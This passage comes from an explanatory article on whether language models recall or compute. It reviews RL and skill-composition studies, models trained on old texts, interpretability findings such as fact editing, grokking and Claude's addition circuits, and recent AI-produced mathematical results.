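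The model learned to combine functions after RL on pairs of functions, but not after RL on single functions. After training on pairs, it could also combine more than two functions, which it had never practised. Training on the model's own correct answers as ordinary text didn't have this effect. The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic on a few given numbers to reach a target number, provided the model already had the basic skills for that puzzle.

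According to a blog post about the study, also titled *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), the base model caught up with the RL model on easy problems as the number of attempts rose, just as in Yue and colleagues' tests. But the RL model stayed well ahead on combinations of three or more functions. Yuan and colleagues think earlier studies missed this because they used problems the base models could already solve fairly often.

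ProRL, another 2025 study, trained an LLM with RL for much longer. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarises ProRL as claiming that the model could then solve some problems that its base model failed even after many attempts. With an ordinary LLM, though, it's hard to know whether RL created a method or uncovered one from pretraining.

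Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language with simple rewriting rules. For example, "ae" can become "c", and "bc" can become "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They pretrained the model only on single steps, then used RL to reward it for reaching the right final symbol within 256 tokens. The hardest problems needed too many single steps to fit within that limit.

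The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", and reused them on other problems.

Training only on successful attempts worked less well than RL because the model also learns any bad steps in those attempts. Suppose a faulty step appears in 25% of successful attempts and 75% of failed ones. A model trained only on the successes learns to take that step a quarter of the time. RL makes the step less likely because it is more common in failures.

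A similar experiment with the LLM Qwen3-4B used logic circuits. The model had learned to remove one part of a circuit at a time, but after RL it also used shortcuts that removed several parts at once. One shortcut replaced "X or (Y xor Y)" with X. "Xor" means that exactly one of two inputs is true, so "Y xor Y" is always false and can be dropped. The model used this shortcut correctly on seven of nine circuits, although training had never demonstrated or required it.

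These combinations are new, but the base model failed the hard problems because it ran out of tokens, and it might have solved some of them with a higher limit. RL clearly taught the models a shorter way to solve these problems, but this doesn't show that they can now solve problems the base model couldn't have solved at any length.

#### When RL fails to produce combinations

Other studies found much less success. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL often brought models above 69% on separate mathematical skills, but they usually failed on problems that combined two skills. On problems that required a different kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practising separate skills isn't enough for combined tasks, but that practising combined tasks improves the separate skills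 too.

This agrees with Yuan and colleagues, whose model also needed to practise pairs. The results differ on whether RL can teach a model to start combining skills when it has seen no worked examples of combining them. *Select and Improve* (2026) used RL to train models on chains of three to five algebra problems, where each problem used the previous one's result. Models that had seen worked examples of two-problem chains improved a lot, while models that knew only the separate skills did not improve.

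A likely reason is that RL needs an occasional success to reward. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem and makes eight attempts, it will succeed at least once less than 1% of the time. Pairs of simple functions may be easy enough to solve by luck, but longer chains often aren't. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), RL alone left a model below 3% on chains of four string functions. Models first trained on examples of combining functions started at 40% to 48%, and RL raised them to between 50% and 61%.

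Once a model can combine two skills, it seems to handle longer combinations more easily. *Composition-RL* (2026) used RL to train models on pairs of math problems in which solving the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-weight model trained this way reached 69% accuracy on three-part problems, compared with 40% after RL on ordinary problems. A 30-billion-weight model reached 78%, compared with 58%.

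A problem's difficulty for a model depends on its structure as well as its length. In Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, models learned to solve Countdown puzzles with more numbers than they had practised, and with new arrangements of operations. They first learned calculations that split into two similar halves, and still had trouble with some long, lopsided ones.

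*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) offers evidence against new abilities, finding that RL changed which answers a model gave without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This is compatible with the model learning new combinations of old steps, which is the most that the positive results show. None of these experiments shows RL producing a new concept. Most used models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, whose developers publish little about their RL.

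### Models that have read only old books

Experiments with invented strings are clean but can't show whether a model could make an important discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more ambitious test of whether a model trained only on text from before 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If the model produced the correct theory, it couldn't be recalling it from a modern textbook.

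*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a language model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It was the largest model of this kind that its makers knew of in April 2026. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines, but they haven't reported any rediscovery.

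One experiment tested whether language models trained only on text from 1930 or earlier could learn to program, a skill that did not exist in its modern form at the time. The prompt contained several short Python programs, and the models had 100 attempts at each new problem. They did far worse than similar models trained on modern text, and solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the prompt included a function that encodes text with a shift cipher, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The idea of reversing a shift cipher is very old, but the model had seen Python only in the prompt.

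Michael Hla tested a smaller model, Machina Mirabilis, on physics. According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, it has 3.3 billion weights and trained on about 22 billion tokens from before 1900. When given the results of later experiments, it sometimes wrote things that sound like modern physics, such as that light must consist of separate pieces. But Isaac Newton had argued two centuries earlier that light consists of particles, so the idea was available in old books. Other answers were muddled, and occasional suggestive sentences don't amount to a theory that predicts measurements.

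Later knowledge is hard to keep out of the training text, because old books can have modern introductions and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Despite filtering, talkie contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that the text had no leaks, because a model can fail to answer questions about events that its training text covered.

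Another check measures the probability a model assigns to descriptions of events after its cut-off. For talkie, this probability falls after 1930, as it should. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cut-off, shows that this check isn't conclusive, because a model whose training data included the work used in the test also assigned lower probability to later history.

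If models of this size failed to discover relativity, the result would also be hard to interpret, because a much larger one might still succeed. talkie was trained on less than 2% as much text as the 15 trillion tokens used for some modern models, and much of its text was full of scanning errors. In one comparison, models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones. An earlier model in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), trained on books from 1880 to 1914, was less fluent and coherent than the books.

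A success would be convincing only if researchers decided in advance which experimental results go into the prompt and how many attempts the model gets. If they included only the results that turned out to matter, they would be doing part of Einstein's work for the model. With 10,000 attempts, a model might write something close to the right theory by chance, and only a reader who already knew modern physics could pick it out.

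## What happens inside the model

A model can reach the same answer by recall or by calculation, so experiments that test only its answers leave some doubt about which it used. Interpretability researchers look for the method inside the network. As a transformer processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how later layers use them.

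### Probes, interventions and circuits

A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's activations. If a probe can predict whose turn it is in a game, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. For example, in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe, then gave them boards that legal play can't produce. Probes separated these boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer tested, yet the models chose moves as if the boards were legal.

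In an intervention, researchers change some of a model's activations and measure the effect on its output. Nagar and Tan ran a model on one board while replacing its activations in a late layer with those from a second board, which had a different best move. The model then chose the second board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the swap. Activations from a random third board had this effect only 12 times, and the same swap in earlier layers had no effect. This is better evidence than a probe provides because it shows that the model's choice depends on those activations. Interventions can still mislead if they force the model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

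Researchers use circuit tracing to try to map a whole chain of dependencies from the prompt to the answer. Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, are a simple example of a circuit.

### Facts as keys and values

The feed-forward layers of a standard transformer hold about two-thirds of its weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argued that these layers work like a memory. Leaving out a constant, the output of a layer is

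output = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here, x is the list of activations entering the layer, and each kᵢ is a key, a pattern that x may match. The function f sets negative match scores to zero. Each vᵢ is a value, which makes some next words more likely and others less likely. The layer adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches x.

The researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia and looked up the training passages that matched each one best. One key responded to text ending in "substitutes" and another to text about television shows. Human annotators found at least one such pattern for every key. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word was the word that followed its key's best-matching passage up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

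This looks like retrieval that blends many memories together. A typical input activated hundreds of a layer's 4,096 memories. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-scoring word was not the top-scoring word of any single memory. Suppose one memory gives "rain" 5 points and "storm" 4, and another gives "wind" 5 and "storm" 4. The total is 8 points for "storm" and 5 each for "rain" and "wind", so the layer's top word is one that neither memory ranked first.

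The formula also covers more than retrieval, because it describes an ordinary two-layer neural network, which can compute as well as store. For example, a key might match "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", with a value that favours numbers ending in 5. This pair is a memory in this sense, but it's also a step in addition. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) more cautiously calls knowledge retrieval "one interpretation" of these layers.

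### Changing one stored fact

If a layer stores a fact, editing that layer should change what the model outputs about it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested this with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights.

First, the researchers looked for where the model recalls a fact. They gave it the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations as it answered "Seattle". They then ran it again with random noise added to the numbers representing "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. Then they kept the noise but restored the original activations at a single position and layer. If "Seattle" became likely again, those activations carried information the model needed.

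Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations in one middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward layers accounted for most of the effect at that position.

Meng and colleagues then edited a single layer. If its weights W turn a key k into a value Wk, the edit has to make one chosen key k* produce a new value v*:

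W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying W′ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which is v*. The edit uses the matrix C, which summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, to disturb other facts as little as possible.

After an edit that changed the Space Needle's location to Paris, the model answered that the landmark was in Paris. In a test with 7,500 false facts, edited models rated the false answer more likely than the true one in 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, they rated the true answer more likely 75.4% of the time, down slightly from 78.1% before editing. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

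This is some of the best evidence for the retrieval account, at least for facts. The edits worked in only one direction, which is consistent with the reversal curse. An edit to "The Space Needle is in Seattle" doesn't change the model's answer to a prompt for Seattle's famous landmark. The exact location of a fact is less certain. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit.

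Edited facts are also hard for a model to reason with. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that after such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to 61.5% of direct questions, but correctly answered only 12.5% of questions that used the new fact as one of several steps. According to *CaKE* (2025), a model handles the second step of a question in later layers, so it may look for the fact after the edited layer has already run. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that writing the same fact into several layers roughly doubled accuracy on two-step questions. A transformer therefore needs a fact to be available at the layer that uses it, rather than consulting one central record as a database would.

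### An algorithm for clock arithmetic

The clearest known example of a procedure learned by a model comes from a tiny one-layer transformer. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained it to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, using about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first the model got the training sums right but nearly all the others wrong, so it had memorised the training sums. After much more training on the same sums, it got the others right too. Researchers call this delayed change "grokking".

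Nanda and colleagues worked out the method the model had learned. It treats each number as an angle, adds the angles of the two inputs a and b, and gives each possible answer c a score of the form

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k runs over a few whole numbers that the model settled on in training. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score.

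On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 makes 2. With k = 1, the answer 2 scores cos 360° = 1, but 3 scores almost as much, cos 330° = 0.87. With k = 5, 2 still scores 1, while 3 scores −0.87. Adding the scores gives the right answer a total of 2 and its neighbour a total of 0, which is why the model needs more than one k. The model adds the angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

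The model failed when the researchers removed the parts of the computation that used these values of k, but removing the rest did not hurt its performance. Nobody had programmed the method or shown the model any trigonometry, so training on examples alone can produce an exact general procedure, even in a network that begins by memorising. However, this network was trained only on addition, with the same few thousand sums repeated for a very long time, while an LLM has to learn addition alongside everything else in its training text.

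### A board inside a game model

Othello is a board game in which players turn over each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in randomly generated legal games. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4", with no description of the board, yet almost all the moves the model predicted were legal.

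Probes could recover the contents of nearly every square from the model's activations. The researchers then changed the activations so that the probe would read one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced it. The model was therefore using a representation of the board to predict moves. A later study led by Nanda found that this representation was simpler than it had first seemed, because the model recorded each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, not as black or white.

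Othello-GPT is strictly a text completer, since it only continues lists of moves. Its training text contained no boards to retrieve, but it learned to keep track of the board because this helps it predict the next move.

### Tracing circuits in Claude

Small networks like these are easier to analyse than commercial LLMs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, their employer. They built a replacement model that imitates Claude's feed-forward layers with 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then traced which features influenced which others, and checked the result by intervening in Claude itself.

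The researchers say this method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these leave out most of what the model was doing. The examples show that Claude sometimes uses certain mechanisms, but not how often.

In one prompt, the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude answered "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California. Claude then answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, this change should not have produced that answer. The trace also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so Claude used a shortcut and two-step reasoning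 at the same time.

Claude recalled a fact at each step, but it used the first fact to choose the second. Chollet doubted that a model could combine steps like this without outside help, although a question about a state capital is a very easy case.

Another case was about planning. Given the first line of a poem, ending in "grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the same point in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the next line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

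They found such features in only about half the poems they examined. Still, the result contradicts a common version of the completion account, which holds that a model producing one word at a time can't plan later words. Nagarajan and colleagues found that next-token training made it hard for their small models to choose the end of an output before the beginning, but Claude does this for at least some rhymes.

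### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude's method for adding two-digit numbers combines recall and calculation. When it answered 36 + 59 without a chain of thought, the researchers found two main paths running in parallel:

| Path | Input features | Combining feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rough size** | One number is near 36, the other near 57 to 60 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
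| **Last digit** | One number ends in 6, the other in 9 | 6 + 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

Claude answers 95 because it is the number ending in 5 closest to its estimate of 92. The last digit corrects the estimate's error of 3, but if the estimate were off by more than 5, the answer would be wrong by 10.

The last digit comes from a memorised table, like the one children learn. This table needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, while a table of all the sums of two numbers below 100 would need 10,000. The estimate narrows the answer down without a stored sum for 36 and 59, but it also relies on a coarse table entry, "near 36 plus near 60". The circuit is therefore a learned procedure built partly from recalled pieces, with no sharp line between looking up and calculating.

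Claude also uses the same table entry outside arithmetic questions. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 + 9" feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude was about to predict the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed to 1998. If Claude had recalled the year from a memorised citation, changing an addition feature shouldn't have changed the prediction. Given the prompt (4 + 5) × 3, Claude used 9 as an intermediate result and answered 27.

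When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Textbooks teach this method, but the trace shows that Claude used a different one. The explanation is a likely continuation of the question, as the completion account would predict, while the sum came from a calculation. A model's description of its own method is therefore weak evidence about what it did.

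### A bag of heuristics

Claude's circuit gives the right answer, but it is messier than the clock algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported something similar in several open models, including Llama 3. The models used what the paper calls a "bag of heuristics", a large set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern and favour the answers that fit it. The models had neither memorised whole sums nor learned one general algorithm.

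For 226 − 68, one neuron might respond because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another because it is even. Neither neuron is enough to determine the answer, but many such neurons together can make 158 the most likely number. When the researchers switched off the neurons whose patterns matched a problem, accuracy on that problem fell.

A method like this covers far more sums than the model has seen, but it works only where enough hints agree and fails where there are too few or one is wrong. This would explain why language models without a chain of thought can do well on short sums and badly on long ones. It may also explain why both sides of the debate find evidence for their view, since each hint resembles a stored association and the hints together resemble a calculation.

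### Directions without a map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether models that predict well have also learned the structure behind their data. They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in New York City. The models almost always suggested turns that a driver could make. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that best fitted a model's routes, the map contained many streets that don't exist, including some that would have had to pass over other streets.

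The researchers exposed the problem by forcing detours. With a wrong turn at just 1% of junctions, a model trained on the shortest routes completed only about two-thirds of its journeys correctly. Recovering from a wrong turn is easier with a mental map than with only a memory of common routes. Models trained on random routes through the city did much better. Similarly, an Othello model trained on random games passed the researchers' tests, but one trained on championship games did not. Skilled play and direct routes rarely reach unusual positions, so a model can predict both well without learning the whole board or map.

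In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group of colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits very accurately. Newton explained orbits with one law, that the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the model a little further to predict forces, then looked for the formula that best matched its predictions. The formula was nothing like Newton's, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas.

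This shows that a model can predict accurately without having found the underlying law. It doesn't show that the model had merely stored orbits, because the solar systems in the test were new. Johannes Kepler's rules predicted the positions of planets well without using the concept of force, decades before Newton explained why planets move as they do. The transformer may have learned procedures more like Kepler's, or a patchwork of approximations. Either would be enough for new instances of the same problem, but not for a scientist who wants to apply one law to planets, tides and falling apples.

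### One direction for recall and reasoning

If LLMs both recall and calculate, something inside them might indicate which they are doing. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, claim to have found it in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They recorded a model's activations at the end of each question, just before it answered, and subtracted one average from another:

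r = average activations on reasoning questions − average activations on recall questions

The result is a direction in the space of activations. Reasoning questions, such as school arithmetic, mostly fell on one side and factual questions on the other, in both English and Chinese. Programming tasks, which need both reasoning and factual knowledge, fell near the boundary.

To test whether the direction affects answers, Hong and colleagues added a multiple of r to the model's activations. Pushing towards reasoning raised Gemma 2's accuracy on difficult reasoning questions from 29.2% to 44.7%, though many other gains were only a point or two. Pushing the other way improved factual recall. It also lowered accuracy more on altered versions of GSM8K problems than on the originals, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had partly memorised the originals.

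They picked 184 questions that a model had answered wrongly and whose activations fell on the unexpected side, then pushed the activations to the other side. Accuracy rose from zero to 21%, but this result is weaker than it looks. Accuracy could not have fallen, and any disturbance might have turned some wrong answers into right ones.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026), a small independent study, qualified the larger claim. It used 400 questions and Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights. A single direction sorted the reasoning questions from the factual ones with 99.75% accuracy, but a simple program that looked only at the words in each question reached 96%. The direction may therefore partly reflect what a question is about, since a question full of quantities looks different from one about a singer's birthplace whatever method the model uses.

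Nabi also compared the model with a version that had been trained with RL. The two kinds of question were still easy to separate, but the direction that separated them had changed. The old and new directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.45, or an angle of roughly 63 degrees. This makes it less likely that the direction is a fixed switch between two modes, but it doesn't refute the effects that Hong and colleagues measured, because Nabi didn't intervene on the activations. In Claude's addition circuit, recall and calculation both contribute to one answer, which is another reason to doubt such a switch.

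### What RL changes inside a small model

In an October 2026 study of tic-tac-toe, Nagar and Tan looked inside three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights at intervals during RL. After training, the models chose a best move 27% to 76% of the time, depending on the model and set-up. Untrained models that had to use the same answer format chose one 0.4% to 8% of the time.

Before RL, probes already identified whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed with perfect accuracy. RL made the stage of the game much more prominent in the middle layers. Probes for strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, and for symmetry between boards did no better after RL. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt drew the board as a grid instead of describing it in words. When two boards were rotations or reflections of each other, the models chose matching moves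 only a little over half the time. Nagar and Tan conclude that RL taught the models to make better use of information already in the prompt, not to form new strategic concepts.

That fits the studies in which RL improved or combined existing skills, but the test was narrow. The researchers read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. A model that found a threat by checking each row in its chain of thought would not have needed to represent the threat at that point.

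## New results in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are a natural test of the retrieval account because there is no solution to copy. Experts can check a proof without knowing how the model produced it, but they also have to check that the problem really was open.

### Solutions that already existed

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. Bloom marks a problem "open" when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had searched the web and found published solutions he had missed. He called the announcement a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the post.

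This was retrieval in the ordinary sense, and a search engine did part of it. The work was useful because an old theorem may answer a question it doesn't mention, but it is not evidence that GPT-5 could solve a new problem.

A model can also draw on work that readers don't notice. In September 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, posted a statement by a co-author of a mathematics paper. An unfinished draft had gone online in January 2025 without the co-author's knowledge, and the co-author believed that AI models had later trained on it. A seven-page AI-written paper on a related subject had since appeared. The co-author may be right, but the draft could have been online without any model learning from it.

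In October, theHigherGeometer quoted the mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, who complained that someone had to reverse-engineer examples found by Claude to discover that they used work by Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun. His complaint is mainly about credit. Mathematicians also build on each other's methods, so the examples could still be new even though the method wasn't.

### Ten unpublished questions

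First Proof, a test from February 2026, was designed to rule out recall. Eleven researchers, including the Fields medalist Martin Hairer, published ten questions that had come up in their own work. They already had an unpublished answer to each, none longer than about five pages. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released the key about a week later.

The best public models wrote confident proofs for all ten questions, but the organisers accepted only two. One of those two questions already had a nearly identical proof in the literature. The models couldn't complete the proof for another question, even though an archived copy of Hairer's website contained a sketch of it.

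Company systems did better. OpenAI tried an unreleased model and at first thought six of its answers were probably right, but reduced the count to five after experts found a mistake. Its staff sometimes encouraged the model to pursue a promising strategy. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which writes, checks and revises its own proofs, answered six questions and declined to answer the other four. Most of the experts consulted accepted all six answers, though some disputed one of them.

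Recall can't explain five or six correct proofs out of ten, even if one of them closely matched a published proof. Each question was about the size of a step in a research paper, so most of the answers were new instances or small new combinations. None solved a problem that other mathematicians had tried without success.

### The unit distance problem

That changed in May 2026. In 1946, Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

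A grid does better if the unit is not its spacing. In a grid with spacing 1, moving 1 step in one direction and 8 in the other covers a distance of √65, and so does moving 4 and 7, because

1² + 8² = 4² + 7² = 65

Counting all directions, each point has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into 1, so a large grid of n points has about 8n unit pairs. Replacing 65 with 1,105 (5 × 13 × 17) gives each point 32 such neighbours and the grid about 16n unit pairs.

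With the best choice for each n, the number of pairs is about

n^(1 + C / log log n)

for some constant C. As n grows, log log n grows too, although extremely slowly, so the exponent falls back towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. In 1984, Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that the number of pairs can't grow faster than n^(4/3), which left a wide gap.

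OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that, for infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) unit pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The proof didn't include a value for δ, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin showed that it can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

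#### How the construction works

Erdős's grid is easier to understand with complex numbers. The point (a, b) becomes a + bi, where i² = −1. Numbers of this kind, with a and b whole, are called Gaussian integers. Some ordinary primes split into factors among them:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from zero. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i. Each prime has two factors to choose from, so there are four products, and rotating each by 90, 180 and 270 degrees gives the other 12 of the 16 points.

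Each further prime p that splits in this way doubles the number of neighbours but requires a grid with about p times as many points. Each new prime is larger than the last, so the number of neighbours grows more and more slowly relative to the number of points, and the exponent drops back to 1.

The new proof replaces the Gaussian integers with larger systems called algebraic number fields. In these, one small prime can split into many factors, so the proof has many more choices without needing ever larger primes. The systems have more than two dimensions, and the proof projects their points onto the plane. If each enlargement doubled the number of neighbours and multiplied the number of points, n, by 1,000, every point would have about n^0.1 neighbours however large n became, since 2 is about 1,000^0.1. The exponent would stay at 1.1.

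The hard part is showing that suitable number fields exist at every size. To do this, the model used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory, which specialists in algebraic number theory have known since the 1960s.

A rough calculation, with δ at 0.014 and C at about 0.69, shows that the new construction is guaranteed to beat the grid only when n has more than 10²¹ digits. The model therefore can't have found it by drawing or trying small arrangements and noticing a pattern.

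#### How new the proof was

OpenAI says that number theorists knew the tools well and were surprised that the tools applied to plane geometry. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at the company, said the model had invented nothing "fundamentally new". Arul Shankar, a number theorist, thought the proof showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". These judgements are compatible, because connecting two known things can take an original idea.

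Bloom, who had objected to the announcement in 2025, asked himself whether mathematicians had learned something about the problem from the proof, and answered with a "moderated yes". The proof suggested to him that number theory has much more to contribute to discrete geometry than people suspected. He expects AI to solve other old problems in the same way, by finding unexpected connections and pushing existing methods to their limits.

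The Fields medallist Tim Gowers called the result a milestone. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, he later wrote that the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that nobody had credited a human with the solution itself or should do so.

The proof is a new and difficult combination. Noga Alon, a leading expert in combinatorial geometry, believes that every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem, yet none had found this proof, even though Erdős's grid already relied on number theory. Most of them expected the conjecture to be true, which may have discouraged them from looking for a counterexample.

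### A discovery that people had nearly made

A computer science result from autumn 2026 gives a rare indication of how much help a model needs. An unreleased Anthropic model found faster algorithms for two standard problems: deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Computer scientists had long assumed that no substantially faster algorithms existed, and had used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

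One of the researchers who wrote up the proof recognised its approach. She and a student had tried it without success on several algebraic objects a few years earlier, and had not published their notes. She gave those notes to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, along with a 1982 paper that contained an object she and the student hadn't tried. Each model found the main step in under half an hour. When she gave them the paper without the notes, each model failed in all three attempts.

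The released models could carry out the idea but didn't produce it themselves, while the unreleased model apparently did. The experiment was small, and the researcher already knew which approach and which paper would work. But it suggests that a single hint can make the difference between a new instance and a new combination. It also suggests that some problems remain open because nobody has had time to try the obvious next step.

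### Navier–Stokes and proofs that are hard to read

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, is to determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can break down in finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved that a flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

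OpenAI released a paper and a second version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two didn't match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

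There is also a dispute about where the ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the problem for a year with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. *anaguma's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes Buckmaster's account of a call in which he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on, or had access to, the Codex sessions containing their drafts. If so, the model may have completed their argument rather than found its own. This is only one side's account, and an outsider can't settle the question by reading the proof.

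The Navier–Stokes result is new in history, but it's too early to say whether it is more than a new combination. Readers face similar difficulties with several other results:

| Result | Announced in 2026 | What outsiders had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture is false | May | A readable proof and a companion paper by mathematicians |
| Navier–Stokes flows can break down | September | A paper and Lean code that don't match |
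| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | October | A 199-page AI-written paper, which experts have since explained |
| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | October | The AI's output, which experts had just begun to study |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | October | The AI's output, which experts had just begun to study |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | October | No proof: a committee was holding back its 1,147 pages |
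| Riemann Hypothesis | November | Lean code that passed independent checks |

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The last of these was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Prime numbers seem to occur at random, but they thin out at a steady rate, so a simple formula can estimate how many there are up to any number x. There are 78,498 primes up to one million, and the formula gives about 78,627. A conjecture Bernhard Riemann made in 1859 implies that the error is never much larger than √x.

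He stated it in terms of the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex values of s where the sum itself makes no sense. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, each zero of this function adds a ripple to the count of primes. If the zero has real part β, the ripple's size is roughly x^β. The Riemann Hypothesis states that β is always ½.

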